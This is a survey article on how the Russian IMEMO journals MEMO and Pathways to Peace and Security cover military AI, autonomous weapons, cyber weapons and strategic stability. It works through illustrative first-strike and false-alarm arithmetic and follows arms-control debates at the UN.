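# Military AI and Strategic Stability in the IMEMO Journals MEMO and Pathways to Peace and Security

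## The two journals and the meaning of strategic stability

The Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO) belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences and studies foreign economies, diplomacy and war. It publishes two academic journals, the larger *Mirovaya ekonomika i mezhdunarodnye otnosheniya* ("World Economy and International Relations", or MEMO) and the smaller *Puti k miru i bezopasnosti* ("Pathways to Peace and Security", or Pathways). They carry Russian writing on nuclear weapons, cyber conflict and new military technology, including military AI and autonomous weapons. Military AI is machine learning and related software used for military tasks, from intelligence analysis to the control of weapons. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Whether AI makes nuclear war more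 likely is partly a question about strategic stability, an older idea that describes a relation between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first.

### The institute and its security center

IMEMO was founded in 1956 as the successor to an institute that had existed from 1925 to 1948, according to Math-Net.Ru, a Russian academic portal. Its profile there says it has over 400 researchers and describes their work as "a reliable basis for political decision-making". Institutes often describe themselves this way, and the description is not evidence that any given article influenced policy. Still, MEMO is close to the state. It lists federal officials among its intended readers and members of the executive and legislature among its authors.

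IMEMO's Center for International Security covers nuclear weapons, arms control, information security and military technology. Alexei Arbatov, who sat on the Soviet delegation to the START I talks on strategic arms and later wrote a 2011 article on nuclear weapons with Vladimir Dvorkin, has headed the Center since 1994, according to the PIR Center, a Russian non-governmental organisation. Within the Center, Andrei Zagorski runs the Department for Disarmament and Conflict Resolution Studies, according to IMEMO's *Andrei Zagorski* page. He also runs a section that, according to IMEMO's *Section for Non-Proliferation and Arms Limitation*, covers topics from nuclear reductions and missile defence to naval and space weapons. Natalia Romashkina heads the information security unit, and IMEMO's *Group of Information Security Problems* lists only her and Victor Mizin as staff. That is a small staff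 for a field that in Russian usage includes harmful content as well as attacks on networks.

### MEMO

According to IMEMO's *Publication Information*, MEMO has come out monthly since July 1957. A page on another journal platform, World Economy and International Relations, dates the founding to 1956 and the first monthly issue to January 1957. July 1957 is the safer date because the journal prints it on its own masthead, as in the February 2025 issue (IMEMO, *Мировая экономика и международные отношения*, 2025). Articles in that issue are in Russian with English abstracts.

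IMEMO and the Academy of Sciences founded the journal, IMEMO publishes it, and an Academy department supervises it. Andrei Ryabov is editor-in-chief. IMEMO's *Editorial Board* lists 36 people, including the institute's president and acting director and scholars from Georgetown, Dundee, Warwick and Shanghai, but not Arbatov, Zagorski or Romashkina. Security is one of 22 standing sections, and many issues have nothing on nuclear weapons. The February 2025 issue dealt with multinational firms, immigration to France, the Taliban and gas markets in the Caucasus.

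Editors first screen each manuscript and may reject it for reasons such as ignorance of the key literature or a "journalistic nature". Manuscripts that pass go to an outside specialist for double-blind review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names. *World Economy and International Relations*' *Editorial Policies* puts the process at two to eight weeks, but publication can take much longer. The lead article of February 2025 was submitted on 27 May 2024, revised in November and accepted on 2 December. The editors also warn that manuscripts received after 1 July will most likely appear the following year. A nine-month lag hardly matters for most of the journal's subjects, but an article on AI can describe systems that are already a generation old by the time it is in print.

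IMEMO's site opens the journal's full texts three months after publication, and its free archive goes back to the mid-1980s. The outside platform sells the same journal at $16 an article or $97 an issue and lists a three-year embargo.

### Pathways and the people who edit it

IMEMO owns, publishes and manages Pathways, according to the institute's *Publications Ethics and Malpractice Statement*, and its Group on Peace and Conflict Studies edits the journal. Ekaterina Stepanova, who heads the group, is editor-in-chief. Her fellow editors are Anna Velikaya, Pavel Ivanov and Natalia Shapiro, and an editorial council with members from eight countries advises them. Readers often mistake Pathways for the house journal of the Center for International Security, which is also part of IMEMO and covers overlapping subjects.

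The group is probably not part of the Center. IMEMO's *Ekaterina Stepanova* page lists her as head of the group and chief research fellow in the Department of International Political Problems, and places neither post in the Center, while Zagorski's page names the Center. IMEMO has not explicitly stated how the two are related, but this is a fairly safe inference from how it lists its people. The confusion may arise because Stepanova did work inside the Center from 2006 to 2009, when she headed a different group, on non-traditional security threats.

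The journal also appears to have originated outside the Center. Until 2012 it was called *Puti k bezopasnosti* ("Ways to Security"), and the AGGB-Katalog library record for that title credits the series to IMEMO's Peace Research Center. The renamed journal continued the old numbering. AGGB-Katalog's record for *Puti k miru i bezopasnosti* lists the first issue of 2012 as number 42, which is why the second issue of 2025 is number 69. The series' start date is less certain, but IMEMO published a volume under the old title in 2001, edited by A.N. Kislov.

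Pathways appears twice a year and publishes articles in Russian and English. They are free to read under a licence that allows non-commercial reuse, and authors pay no fees. The journal also uses double-blind review, after an initial screening by the editors. Reasons for rejection at that stage include "major biases in favour of a certain side or viewpoint", though one can only judge how strictly the editors apply that rule article by article. The editors work under Russian law, and footnotes in the journal's lists mark organisations that Russia has banned as terrorist.

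IMEMO's *General requirements for authors* describes the journal's scope as armed conflict and other collective violence, peace-building and human security. Nuclear deterrence and AI are at the edge of that scope, but technology has recently become more central. The first issue of 2025 led with the "weaponization" of digital platforms and information and communication technologies (ICT, the term Russian authors often use where others write "cyber"), meaning their conversion from civilian tools into means of conflict. Members of the Center do write for Pathways. Zagorski, for example, contributed an article on Ukraine and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in 2022.

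### What the 1990 statement asks for

The usual reference point for strategic stability is a joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union issued on 1 June 1990, while they were finishing the START treaty (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library 1990). In the next round of talks, the two sides were to seek agreements that would "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish an appropriate relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. These aims amount to a definition of strategic stability, although the statement does not give one explicitly. A nuclear relationship is stable when each side's forces can survive an attack well enough that attacking first gains nothing. The aims do not include equal numbers of weapons, and the relationship between two countries with identical arsenals could still be dangerously unstable if each could destroy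 the other's on the ground.

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. *Retaliation* is the attack the victim can still launch in return. Deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, so the number of weapons a country owns matters less than the number it would have left after a first strike.

This explains why the two governments singled out missiles with several warheads. In a hypothetical case where an attacker uses two warheads against each launcher, it needs 200 warheads to destroy 100 single-warhead missiles, but only 20 to destroy ten missiles with ten warheads each. The more a country concentrates its warheads, the more an attacker gains by striking first, so the statement calls for less concentration and for priority to "highly survivable systems".

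A country with *missile defence*, the ability to intercept incoming missiles or warheads, would have less to fear from starting a war if it could strike first and then shoot down the weakened reply. This explains the insistence on treating offence and defence together. A later American-Russian statement, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999), called the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting such defences, "a cornerstone of strategic stability". The United States left the treaty in 2002.

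*Early warning* means the satellites and radars that detect a missile launch. With enough warning, leaders can fire their own missiles before the attacking warheads land, so that the strike hits empty launchers. But they must decide within minutes, using sensor data that may be wrong. Each side therefore has an interest in the other's warning system working properly, and in June 2000 the U.S. and Russian presidents signed a memorandum on a joint center for exchanging early-warning data and launch notifications (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2000). Warning systems are part of *nuclear command and control*: the people, sensors, communications and procedures used to warn, order and restrain nuclear forces.

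The negotiators were already concerned about new technology in 1990. They wanted measures to lower the risk of nuclear war arising from accident, miscalculation, terrorism or an "unexpected technological breakthrough", though they did not specify what kind of breakthrough they meant.

### An invented example

The numbers that follow are invented and describe no real country. A state has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and an enemy strikes first. Call the share of launchers destroyed *d*. The survivors fire back, and the enemy's defences intercept a share *i* of what they fire. The number of warheads that arrive is

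100 × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *i*).

| Invented case | *d* | *i* | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.20 | 32 |
| Attacker finds and destroys more launchers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Attacker builds better defences instead | 0.60 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Victim launches before the strike lands | 0 | 0.20 | 80 |

Thirty-two warheads would be a catastrophe for any country, and no sane government would invite it. Four would still be horrific, but a leader who believed that war was coming anyway might consider striking first. To cut the number from thirty-two to four through missile defence, the attacker would have to raise its interception rate from 20% to 90%.

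Better detection of mobile launchers could raise *d* this much. An attacker can look up a silo's position years ahead, but a mobile launcher, a missile on a heavy truck, survives by moving. For such launchers, *d* depends mainly on whether the attacker can find them and track them until its missiles arrive. If every launcher found is destroyed, raising *d* from 0.60 to 0.95 means finding 35 more trucks. A program that picks trucks out of satellite or radar images could reduce retaliation as much as an enormous improvement in missile defence, yet an arms treaty that counts missiles would not count it.

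Losing five more launchers matters more when fewer are left. Going from 60 destroyed to 65 cuts the retaliation by an eighth, from 32 warheads to 28, while going from 90 to 95 halves it, from eight to four. The formula also overstates the victim's retaliation in one respect, because it treats interception as a fixed percentage, whereas real defences have a limited stock of interceptors. In the starting case the defence stops eight warheads out of 40. If it can still stop eight when only five launchers survive, nothing arrives. A defence far too small to do much against a full retaliation might therefore stop the few warheads left after a first strike, so detection and missile defence are worse in combination than either looks alone.

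The example leaves out submarines, bombers, decoys, and the attacker's need to hit nearly everything at once. It also assumes that both sides know *d*. In practice neither does, and the victim's estimate matters as much as the true value. A government that fears its trucks have become visible has a reason to rely on launching on warning, the last row of the table, which makes 80 warheads available but leaves only minutes to rule out a false alarm. Better detection can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if nobody intends to strike first.

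### How the articles were found, and what the search could miss

An article counts as evidence of what MEMO and Pathways contain only if one of them printed it, which excludes a lot of relevant work. "Strategic Stability after the Cold War", a 2010 IMEMO booklet by Arbatov, Dvorkin and two colleagues, is listed beside IMEMO's *Пути к безопасности* (2001) and would be an obvious source, but it was published separately. Arbatov and Ivanov wrote *Untangling the Knot of Strategic Arms Control* for an American organisation's website, so it is also excluded.

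The articles came from searches by subject and author and from the indexes on IMEMO's site. The search did not cover either archive in full. MEMO's index, IMEMO's *Authors by year*, covers 1957 to 1962 and 1984 to 2026. The gap hardly matters for AI, but it includes the years in which Washington and Moscow negotiated the ABM Treaty. The title-by-title check of this index covered only the first six issues of 2026, which contain about seventy articles, none with artificial intelligence in its title. The Pathways archive runs from 2010 to 2025, and the check covered the full contents for 2021 and the English-language articles from 2014 on.

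No shortcut for searching these archives is fully reliable. IMEMO's *Articles in English* omits a 2021 Pathways article on whether states could control the spread of cyber weapons. IMEMO's *Weapons and Arms Control* heading brings up two articles from 2023, one of them on drones in Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, but not the cyber weapons article, which is under a separate heading, "Arms control". Searching by department can also miss articles, because researchers publish outside their department's subject. Two members of Zagorski's arms-control section published in MEMO in 2026, one on the South Caucasus and the other on world hunger. Titles don't show everything an article covers either, and an article on British defence policy may well discuss AI.

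Some obstacles to searching the journals are clerical. IMEMO's site prints the journal's English name as "World Eñonomy", and another platform has "World esonomy", so an exact search for the proper title can miss both. That second platform, IMEMO's *World Economy and International Relations*, still showed February 2025 as the current issue a year later. MEMO's newest issues also stay closed for three months. A search may therefore fail to find a subject that either journal has covered, and a yearly count of AI articles on this basis would mean very little.

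## AI, autonomous weapons and the nuclear balance

Neither journal has published much on AI and nuclear weapons. Searches of the two archives from 2017 to 2026 found one MEMO article on autonomous weapons, one Pathways article on drones, and nothing on AI in nuclear command and control, though an article may discuss that topic without indicating so in its title. MEMO has published more on older technologies that could weaken retaliation, such as missile defence, and some of the reasoning in those articles also applies to AI.

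### Arbatov on new weapons and old treaties

Arbatov and Dvorkin (2011) write in *Strategic Stability before and after Cold War* that Moscow and Washington long meant different things by "strategic stability". The June 1990 statement gave them a shared, though very general, definition. This largely replaced the older principle of "equality and equal security", which Arbatov and Dvorkin consider too amorphous to have bound anyone. Under the older principle, a government could object to a new weapon simply because only the other side had it, whereas the 1990 definition requires it to show that the weapon makes striking first more attractive.

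Arbatov and Dvorkin expect new threats to erode stability "inevitably" and to make nuclear use more likely, whether in combat or by terrorists. The prediction about terrorists does not fit the 1990 definition well, since a terrorist group has no launchers to destroy. The 2011 article's keywords include "pre-emptive strike" but not AI. Still, the same test applies to any new weapon, whether it is a missile or a program.

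*Arms and Diplomacy* (Arbatov, 2020) criticises experts who thought that new technology had made arms treaties pointless. It followed Arbatov's two 2019 MEMO articles, "Intangible Matter" and "Myths and Realities of Arms Control", and appeared the year after the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. He writes that some specialists in the military and the defence industry greeted the crisis with relief, because they had a clear enemy again. They thought a nuclear war could be won and that treaties only hindered building the weapons to win it. Karaganov and Suslov, two scholars at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, were optimistic for different reasons. They argue that changes in the military landscape have made traditional limits "ineffective or even senseless". Arbatov quotes their proposal to strengthen deterrence through dialogue and agreed rules of the game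 instead of trying to overcome it through disarmament.

Arbatov replies that the American and Russian share of nuclear weapons has barely fallen in thirty years, despite deep cuts, which counts against the optimists' claim that a world with many nuclear powers has outgrown bilateral treaties. He also rejects their claim that the newest weapons are beyond arms control. Revolutionary military technology has appeared regularly throughout history, he argues, and for five decades negotiators coped with it whenever governments wanted an agreement. He concludes that arms control can still substantially reduce the threat from new weapons, and that many of them can eventually be limited only if it continues. The article lists "autonomous systems" among its ten keywords, along with hypersonic, orbital, cyber and laser weapons.

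The historical argument is strong for weapons that inspectors can count, but weaker for software. A drone that needs an operator and a drone that picks its own targets may be the same aircraft running different code, and an inspector could not tell them apart from the outside. The argument about warhead shares doesn't apply to AI either, because Russia and the United States together own most of the world's nuclear weapons but not most of its AI. China is a leading AI developer, and private companies do much of the work.

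Arbatov can still reasonably answer that a treaty need not mention software. The danger from a program that finds launchers depends on the missiles an attacker can fire at them, and treaties can limit missiles. But his conclusion makes the survival of nuclear arms control a precondition for everything else, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

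### Missile defence as a precedent

MEMO has published at least two articles on American missile defence in recent years. Krivolapov (2021, no. 11) covers the Biden administration's policy. *Transformation of U.S. Missile Defense Policy* (Chekov, 2023) cites that article and addresses a newer problem, defence against hypersonic boost-glide weapons. A rocket carries such a weapon to high speed. The weapon then glides through the upper atmosphere and can manoeuvre on the way to its target, so its path is harder to predict than an ordinary warhead's.

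Chekov, who works at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, concludes that the new defences are mainly about China. The planned systems are meant for gliders of short and intermediate range, and when he wrote, only China had gliders of less than intercontinental range in service. The future interceptors would also be based at sea, which suits a conflict in the Pacific. On this reading, the United States wants a stronger conventional position in Asia, and the defences would have little effect on Russian intercontinental retaliation. That was a reasonable inference in early 2023, but American aims have widened since then. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole country, meant to stop attacks from adversaries including Russia and China.

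Chekov's argument about arms control is more useful for AI. He writes that the hardest part of the American plan is making sensors and interceptors work together within a single command and communication system. Once they do, a limit on any one part could make the whole system much less effective, so Washington would have a strong reason to refuse limits of any kind. He thinks this may leave room only for confidence-building measures that offer some transparency and predictability. He is noticeably more pessimistic than Arbatov, perhaps because they have different kinds of objects in mind. Treaties have worked best on separate items such as launchers.

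AI is an even harder case. The same image-recognition software might sort satellite pictures for missile defence, targeting and early warning, and a government that accepted limits on one use would worry about the other two. Chekov could infer a purpose from ships and missile ranges, but outsiders have no such clues about software. Its owner can also improve it without building anything a satellite would see, so a worried opponent may assume the worst.

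The attacker cannot be sure that the software works either, because nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire arsenal. This uncertainty may both frighten the potential victim and restrain the potential attacker. It is hard to say which effect would be larger in a crisis.

The same technology can both weaken and strengthen stability. The chapter on arms control in PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons* gives hypersonic missiles as an example. They weaken stability by making it easier to destroy an opponent's forces, but strengthen it by making retaliation more certain, because they can get through missile defences. The chapter gives AI as another important example. The comparison is apt because a program that helps an attacker search for mobile launchers could also help their owner choose routes and hiding places.

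### Autonomous weapons and drones

The most direct treatment of the subject in either journal is *International Regulations of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) by Sharikov, who is at the Academy's Institute of Europe, not IMEMO. The paper compares how the United States, the Europeans and the United Nations have approached rules for such weapons. It draws largely on earlier scholarship and policy documents, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, updated in January 2023, and NATO's 2021 AI strategy.

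Sharikov says one of the most serious concerns is that autonomous weapons are dispensable and fairly cheap to replace. They also need no additional operators. He infers that they could give their owner a significant strategic advantage and "break the balance of military power". He cites an August 2023 speech in which Kathleen Hicks, then the U.S. deputy defense secretary, announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

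Whether the argument about cheap autonomous weapons concerns strategic stability depends on how stability is defined. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, 2023), a comparison of American and Russian discourse, defines it broadly as the absence of incentives for armed conflict between nuclear powers. Cheap autonomous weapons could well matter on that definition, because they might make a conventional war look winnable. On the narrower 1990 definition, the argument is incomplete unless someone shows that large numbers of these weapons can destroy launchers, warning radars or command posts, or stop a retaliation. Sharikov does cite sources that connect the two subjects, including Altmann and Sauer's article on autonomous weapons and strategic stability and a 2023 Senate bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

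Sharikov regards the United Nations as the key forum for regulation. A Group of Governmental Experts had been discussing autonomous weapons there for years without completing its recommendations. In 2023 some states took the matter to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and Russia was among those that called this premature. Sharikov overstates the resulting resolution by describing it as a ban. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. Russia's preference for the expert group is understandable, because the group works by consensus, so any member can block a result.

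Pathways has covered the subject through the use of drones in combat. Tselitsky (2023), in *The use of unmanned aerial vehicles in armed conflicts*, examines Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and predicts that future armies will send drones in large groups and several waves, which air defences would struggle to handle. Some drones would scout, others would carry weapons, and others would be loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Tselitsky, who works at IMEMO's Center for International Security, also warns that small states and armed groups are acquiring drones and that exports may escape control.

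He does not extend the argument to nuclear forces, but a Ukrainian raid in June 2025 showed that it can apply to them. Ukraine launched small drones from trucks deep inside Russia and destroyed several long-range bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons. An enemy would once have needed long-range missiles to hit these aircraft. However, bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of a nuclear force to attack, so the raid is only weak evidence about the vulnerability of silos or submarines.

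Marianna Yevtodyeva and Tselitsky reportedly published an earlier Pathways article on military drones in 2019, but this is unconfirmed. The article is not listed under the journal's arms-control heading, which is incomplete, and Yevtodyeva cites no Pathways article in her later work on drone purchases. Both omissions are weak evidence that the article does not exist.

Most of the drone research that can be confirmed as Yevtodyeva's appeared outside the two journals. In *Military Unmanned Systems*, published in a Moscow University journal, Yevtodyeva and Oznobishchev (2020) sort these systems into aerial, ground and maritime types and are pessimistic about limiting them. They expect a growing market to hinder controls, and manufacturers to adjust their products to fit categories with looser export rules. In *New Trends in the Procurement and Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, published in a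 different Academy journal, Yevtodyeva (2024) reports that armed forces are buying fewer heavy drones and more small ones, including civilian models with altered software. She and Konstantin Bogdanov also wrote about lethal autonomous weapons for the journal *Polis* in 2022. IMEMO's researchers have therefore worked on these subjects more than its own two journals suggest.

### Faster decisions, false alarms and visible launchers

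People who think AI makes nuclear war more likely usually argue that it speeds up decisions, produces false warnings or exposes launchers. The idea that the faster side wins owes much to the American colonel John Boyd, whom Sharikov credits with helping to explain autonomy in war. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster keeps the other off balance. Speed helps a fighter pilot, but a president deciding whether an attack is real has more reason to want time.

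AI might give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, that detecting and assessing it takes eight, and that sending orders and launching takes seven. That leaves ten minutes to decide. If software cuts detection and assessment to three minutes, the leader has fifteen. But faster software is dangerous if governments use it to commit themselves sooner, or if automated conventional forces escalate a war before anyone has decided to let them. The claim that "AI speeds up war" is therefore too vague, because the effect depends heavily on which step becomes faster.

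False warning is easier to quantify. Suppose a hypothetical system detects 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and sunlight reflected off clouds, and mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an attack. It never misses a real attack, which comes once in 1,000 years. Over that period it raises 1,000 false alarms and one true one. Software that makes a tenth as many mistakes would cut the false alarms to 100. This large improvement is the core of the case that AI can make warning safer. But about 99% of the alarms would still be false, and officers who had seen the system work well for years might be more inclined to believe the next alarm.

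A second sensor helps more. If a radar repeats only one in 100 of the satellites' mistakes, one false alarm in the whole period gets past both. The second sensor helps because the two systems fail for different reasons. If one program interprets the data from both, it may make the same mistake twice, which removes much of the protection. Human judgement has also served as a separate check. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles.

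Dmitry Stefanovich of IMEMO has written, outside the two journals, that Russia's armed forces use AI or plan to use it to enhance missile attack warning, among other tasks. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2024) lists reasons why adoption in the nuclear field could be slow, including unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack and a lack of good data. AI models have improved a lot since then, but the data problem is unusually hard to solve because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train on.

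Engineers met a similar difficulty in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a missile shield partly in space. The shield would presumably be used in war only once. A 1988 study for the U.S. Congress, cited in *Arms and Diplomacy*, concluded that the software might well fail catastrophically when that happened.

The threat to launchers is the most serious of the three for strategic stability, because it directly affects a country's ability to retaliate. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, have examined whether AI could enable a "brilliant first strike" that leaves the victim unable to respond. Because launchers are rare, the attacker faces the same problem of false alarms as a warning officer. Suppose a country hides 100 mobile launchers among 100,000 heavy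 lorries. A program that recognises 95 of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers would produce a list of 1,095 targets, of which 1,000 are lorries. Few attackers could strike that many. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, the list would shrink to 195 targets, which a large nuclear power could strike.

Better software could therefore remove a protection, so it would be unwise to rely on present error rates. But better software would not solve all of the attacker's problems. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away half an hour after a satellite detected it, and clouds and decoys make it hard to follow. The five launchers that the program missed could still fire back.

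One of Arbatov's keywords, "cost-effectiveness criterion", probably refers to a rule from the American debate over missile defence in the 1980s. Under that rule, a defence was worth building only if adding to it cost less than the enemy would have to spend to overcome the addition. The same comparison applies to hiding missile launchers and finding them. Software costs almost nothing to copy, which favours the attacker, but the satellites that supply its data are expensive and an inflatable decoy launcher is cheap.

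## Cyber weapons, digital platforms and technological rivalry

Software is hard to keep from spreading because it costs almost nothing to copy. In *Is the regime of control over proliferation of cyber weapons feasible?*, Sebekin (2021) concludes that governments probably could not control cyber weapons as they control weapons of mass destruction. The article appeared in the second 2021 issue of Pathways. Sebekin is a lecturer at Irkutsk State University, not an IMEMO researcher.

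### Controlling cyber weapons

A cyber weapon is, roughly, software that damages or disables other people's computers or the machines those computers control. Sebekin writes that Russia long held that the world needed a regime to stop such weapons from spreading, while the United States denied that one was feasible or justified. According to the PIR Center, Moscow has a legal motive for seeking a ban, which would leave the owners of cyber weapons without grounds to claim self-defence after a cyberattack. The Americans do not believe that Russia has refrained from arming itself with cyber weapons.

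Sebekin had earlier sided with Moscow in this dispute, when Sebekin and Storchilov (2020) complained in *New US Approaches to Risk Reduction in Cyberspace* that Washington seemed set on "doing anything other than what Russia suggests". In Pathways he is closer to the American view, at least in doubting that control of cyber weapons would work. His reasons include their wide availability, their "scalability effect" and the difficulty of identifying them.

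The history of EternalBlue, a U.S. National Security Agency program for breaking into Windows computers, illustrates the first two. An anonymous group published it in April 2017, and by the end of June two worldwide attacks had used it. Western governments blamed one on North Korea and the other on Russia. Neither attack required building a factory or smuggling anything across a border. A country that wants a nuclear weapon, by contrast, needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large enough for inspectors to find.

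Cyber weapons are hard to identify because attackers and defenders use many of the same programs. Security firms break into their clients' networks to test them, and criminals use pirated copies of the firms' software. A 2021 Belfer Center paper by American and Russian authors quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who wrote that the difference between a weapon and a non-weapon may be "a single line of code" or the user's intent. Its authors agreed that mistrust and different approaches ruled out a binding treaty between the two countries for the time being.

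Without a workable definition, inspectors would not know what to look for. Even with one, verification would be difficult because many cyber weapons depend on a flaw that the target does not know about. Inspectors can count a missile without disabling it, but showing them such a cyber weapon reveals the flaw, which the other side can then repair. A government could not prove how many of these weapons it has without making them useless, and it could hardly prove that it has none.

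Sebekin therefore proposes to control use instead of possession. His regime could include a ban on attacking certain targets, agreed "red lines" and a shared database of vulnerabilities and malware. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 set a precedent by banning the use of chemical weapons while letting countries keep them. A ban on use avoids the need to inspect anyone's computers, but it depends on the victim being able to identify the attacker, which is harder in a cyberattack than it usually was in a gas attack.

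Hackers can imitate one another. Those who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted code that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. As an invented example, suppose countries A and B are equally likely to have carried out an attack, and the malware resembles A's earlier work. If such a resemblance appears in 80% of A's attacks and 20% of B's, because B sometimes copies A, there is an 80% chance that A is responsible. A government that retaliated on this evidence would hit the wrong country one time in five. More clues of the same kind would add little, since a careful imitator copies all of them. Intelligence from inside the attacker's government would add much more, but the victim may not want to reveal that it has any.

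The two governments briefly tried something like Sebekin's ban on certain targets. In June 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits. Officials then held talks, which stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The episode was too short to show whether the list restrained anyone.

Russia might have resisted the proposed database. In 2020 it objected to a UN draft that proposed many "repositories", or databases, because others could use them as leverage to expose a country's position on sensitive national security matters. Those databases covered all the subjects of the UN talks, not just malware, but a list of vulnerabilities is more sensitive than most of what they would have held. Each government would also have a reason to contribute the flaws it had no use for and keep the most useful ones to itself.

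The most valuable ban for strategic stability would cover nuclear command and control. Romashkina (2022), writing for the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, quotes a December 2020 warning by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, that interference with the control systems for nuclear weapons was raising the risk of incidents. Such a ban would be unusually hard to observe, because an intruder who can read the messages in a warning network may also be able to alter them, and the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. In a crisis, a government that found an intruder might conclude that it was about to lose its warning or its ability to send orders, which would give it a reason to act while it still had both.

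### The negotiations at the United Nations

Romashkina's MEMO article on information security at the UN probably dates from late 2020, since she last consulted a source at the end of August that year. About two-thirds of its sources are UN documents. They include the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which Russia proposed in 1998, and the 2011 and 2015 letters in which Russia, China and several Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct. She also cites a press report on Israel's May 2019 bombing of a Gaza building that it said housed Hamas hackers.

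Romashkina (2019) makes a fuller case for UN rules in *Global Military Political Problems in International Informational Security*, arguing that hostile military and political use of ICT has become a critical problem and that governments need international mechanisms to manage it. She is particularly concerned about military sites that form part of a country's critical infrastructure. Russian diplomats call her field "international information security".

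For most of this history, small committees called Groups of Governmental Experts did the work behind closed doors. The 2015 group, with members from 20 countries including Russia, China and the United States, agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). UNIDIR's *International law* (2026) recounts that the group also named principles of the UN Charter that matter most for states' use of ICT, including sovereign equality and refraining from the use of force. The next group had 25 members and failed in 2017. One of the main disputes was over how a state may respond to a cyberattack, including whether it may invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter.

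The dispute over Article 51 concerned whether a cyberattack can count as an armed attack. If it can, the victim may claim a right to respond with missiles or bombs. That reading favors governments with stronger conventional forces, so weaker ones have reason to resist it. The Israeli air strike showed that a military response to hackers was possible, although Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire at the time.

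In 2018 the UN General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions. The American one set up another expert group, and the Russian one set up an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which every UN member could join. According to *Regulating Cyberspace*, a report by the European research project ENSURED, the two groups worked in parallel on similar questions from 2019 to 2021, though the OEWG had the broader mandate. In its 2020 comments on the OEWG's draft report, Moscow complained that the text would hand the negotiations to the expert group and replace real action with "half-measures".

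Both groups nonetheless reached consensus in 2021, and a second OEWG ran until 2025. In July 2025 its members agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The idea predates the OEWG. UNIDIR's *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) traces the first reference to a regular dialogue with broad participation to the 2015 expert report. The Global Mechanism held its organizational session in March 2026, where members argued over who would appoint the co-facilitators of its two thematic groups. The appointments matter because the co-facilitators will shape the groups' agendas and pass on their recommendations, as Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* points out.

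Russia has obtained the kind of forum it wanted, permanent and open to all states, but no treaty on how states may use cyber weapons. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024 after a Russian initiative, is binding, but it deals with criminals and police cooperation. Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov (2025), writing in MGIMO's journal, think the voluntary norms help stability by giving governments clearer expectations of one another, but have less legitimacy because no treaty contains them.

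A treaty would probably add less than this suggests. It would face the same problems with attribution and verification as Sebekin's regime, and a government prepared to deny an attack could also deny breaking a treaty. The disagreement over content may be harder to resolve. According to Digital Watch, the resolutions that created the two OEWGs covered matters such as propaganda, which the expert reports had not. Western governments worry that rules on harmful information would justify censorship, while Moscow considers hostile information part of the threat.

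### Technological blocs and semiconductors

Governments can also fight over who makes the technology and who may buy it. Ivan Danilin (2021), who heads IMEMO's science and innovation department, discussed the "technological war" between the United States and China in the first Pathways issue of 2021. He dates the conflict to 2017–2018 and argues that it arose because, as China grew stronger and relations worsened, the risks of liberal globalisation began to outweigh its benefits for Washington. In *The U.S.-China Tech War*, a chapter for a Japanese defence institute, he writes that the process started with the sanctions on the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE.

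Danilin's central concept is "neo-technonationalism". Techno-nationalism is the belief that a country's security and standing depend on its own technology, so the state should promote that technology at home and keep it from rivals. He traces the idea to Asia and argues that market changes pushed Washington to adopt its own version. Because China has similar policies and the European Union pursues "digital sovereignty", he expects technological "blocs" to form and compete to spread their own platforms.

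Danilin thinks dialogue could become possible again because the world economy will need further development and because the great powers will see more clearly where their interests overlap as new digital technologies mature. But he adds that the geopolitical conflict between Washington and Beijing leaves little room for serious compromise.

The prediction about blocs has held up fairly well. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and China has since restricted exports of several metals that chipmakers use. The condition about maturity looks weaker. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though the chip restrictions were in force and AI had changed so quickly since 2021 that governments had had little chance to settle what they wanted from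 it. They probably reached this narrow understanding because neither country had to give up anything it wanted.

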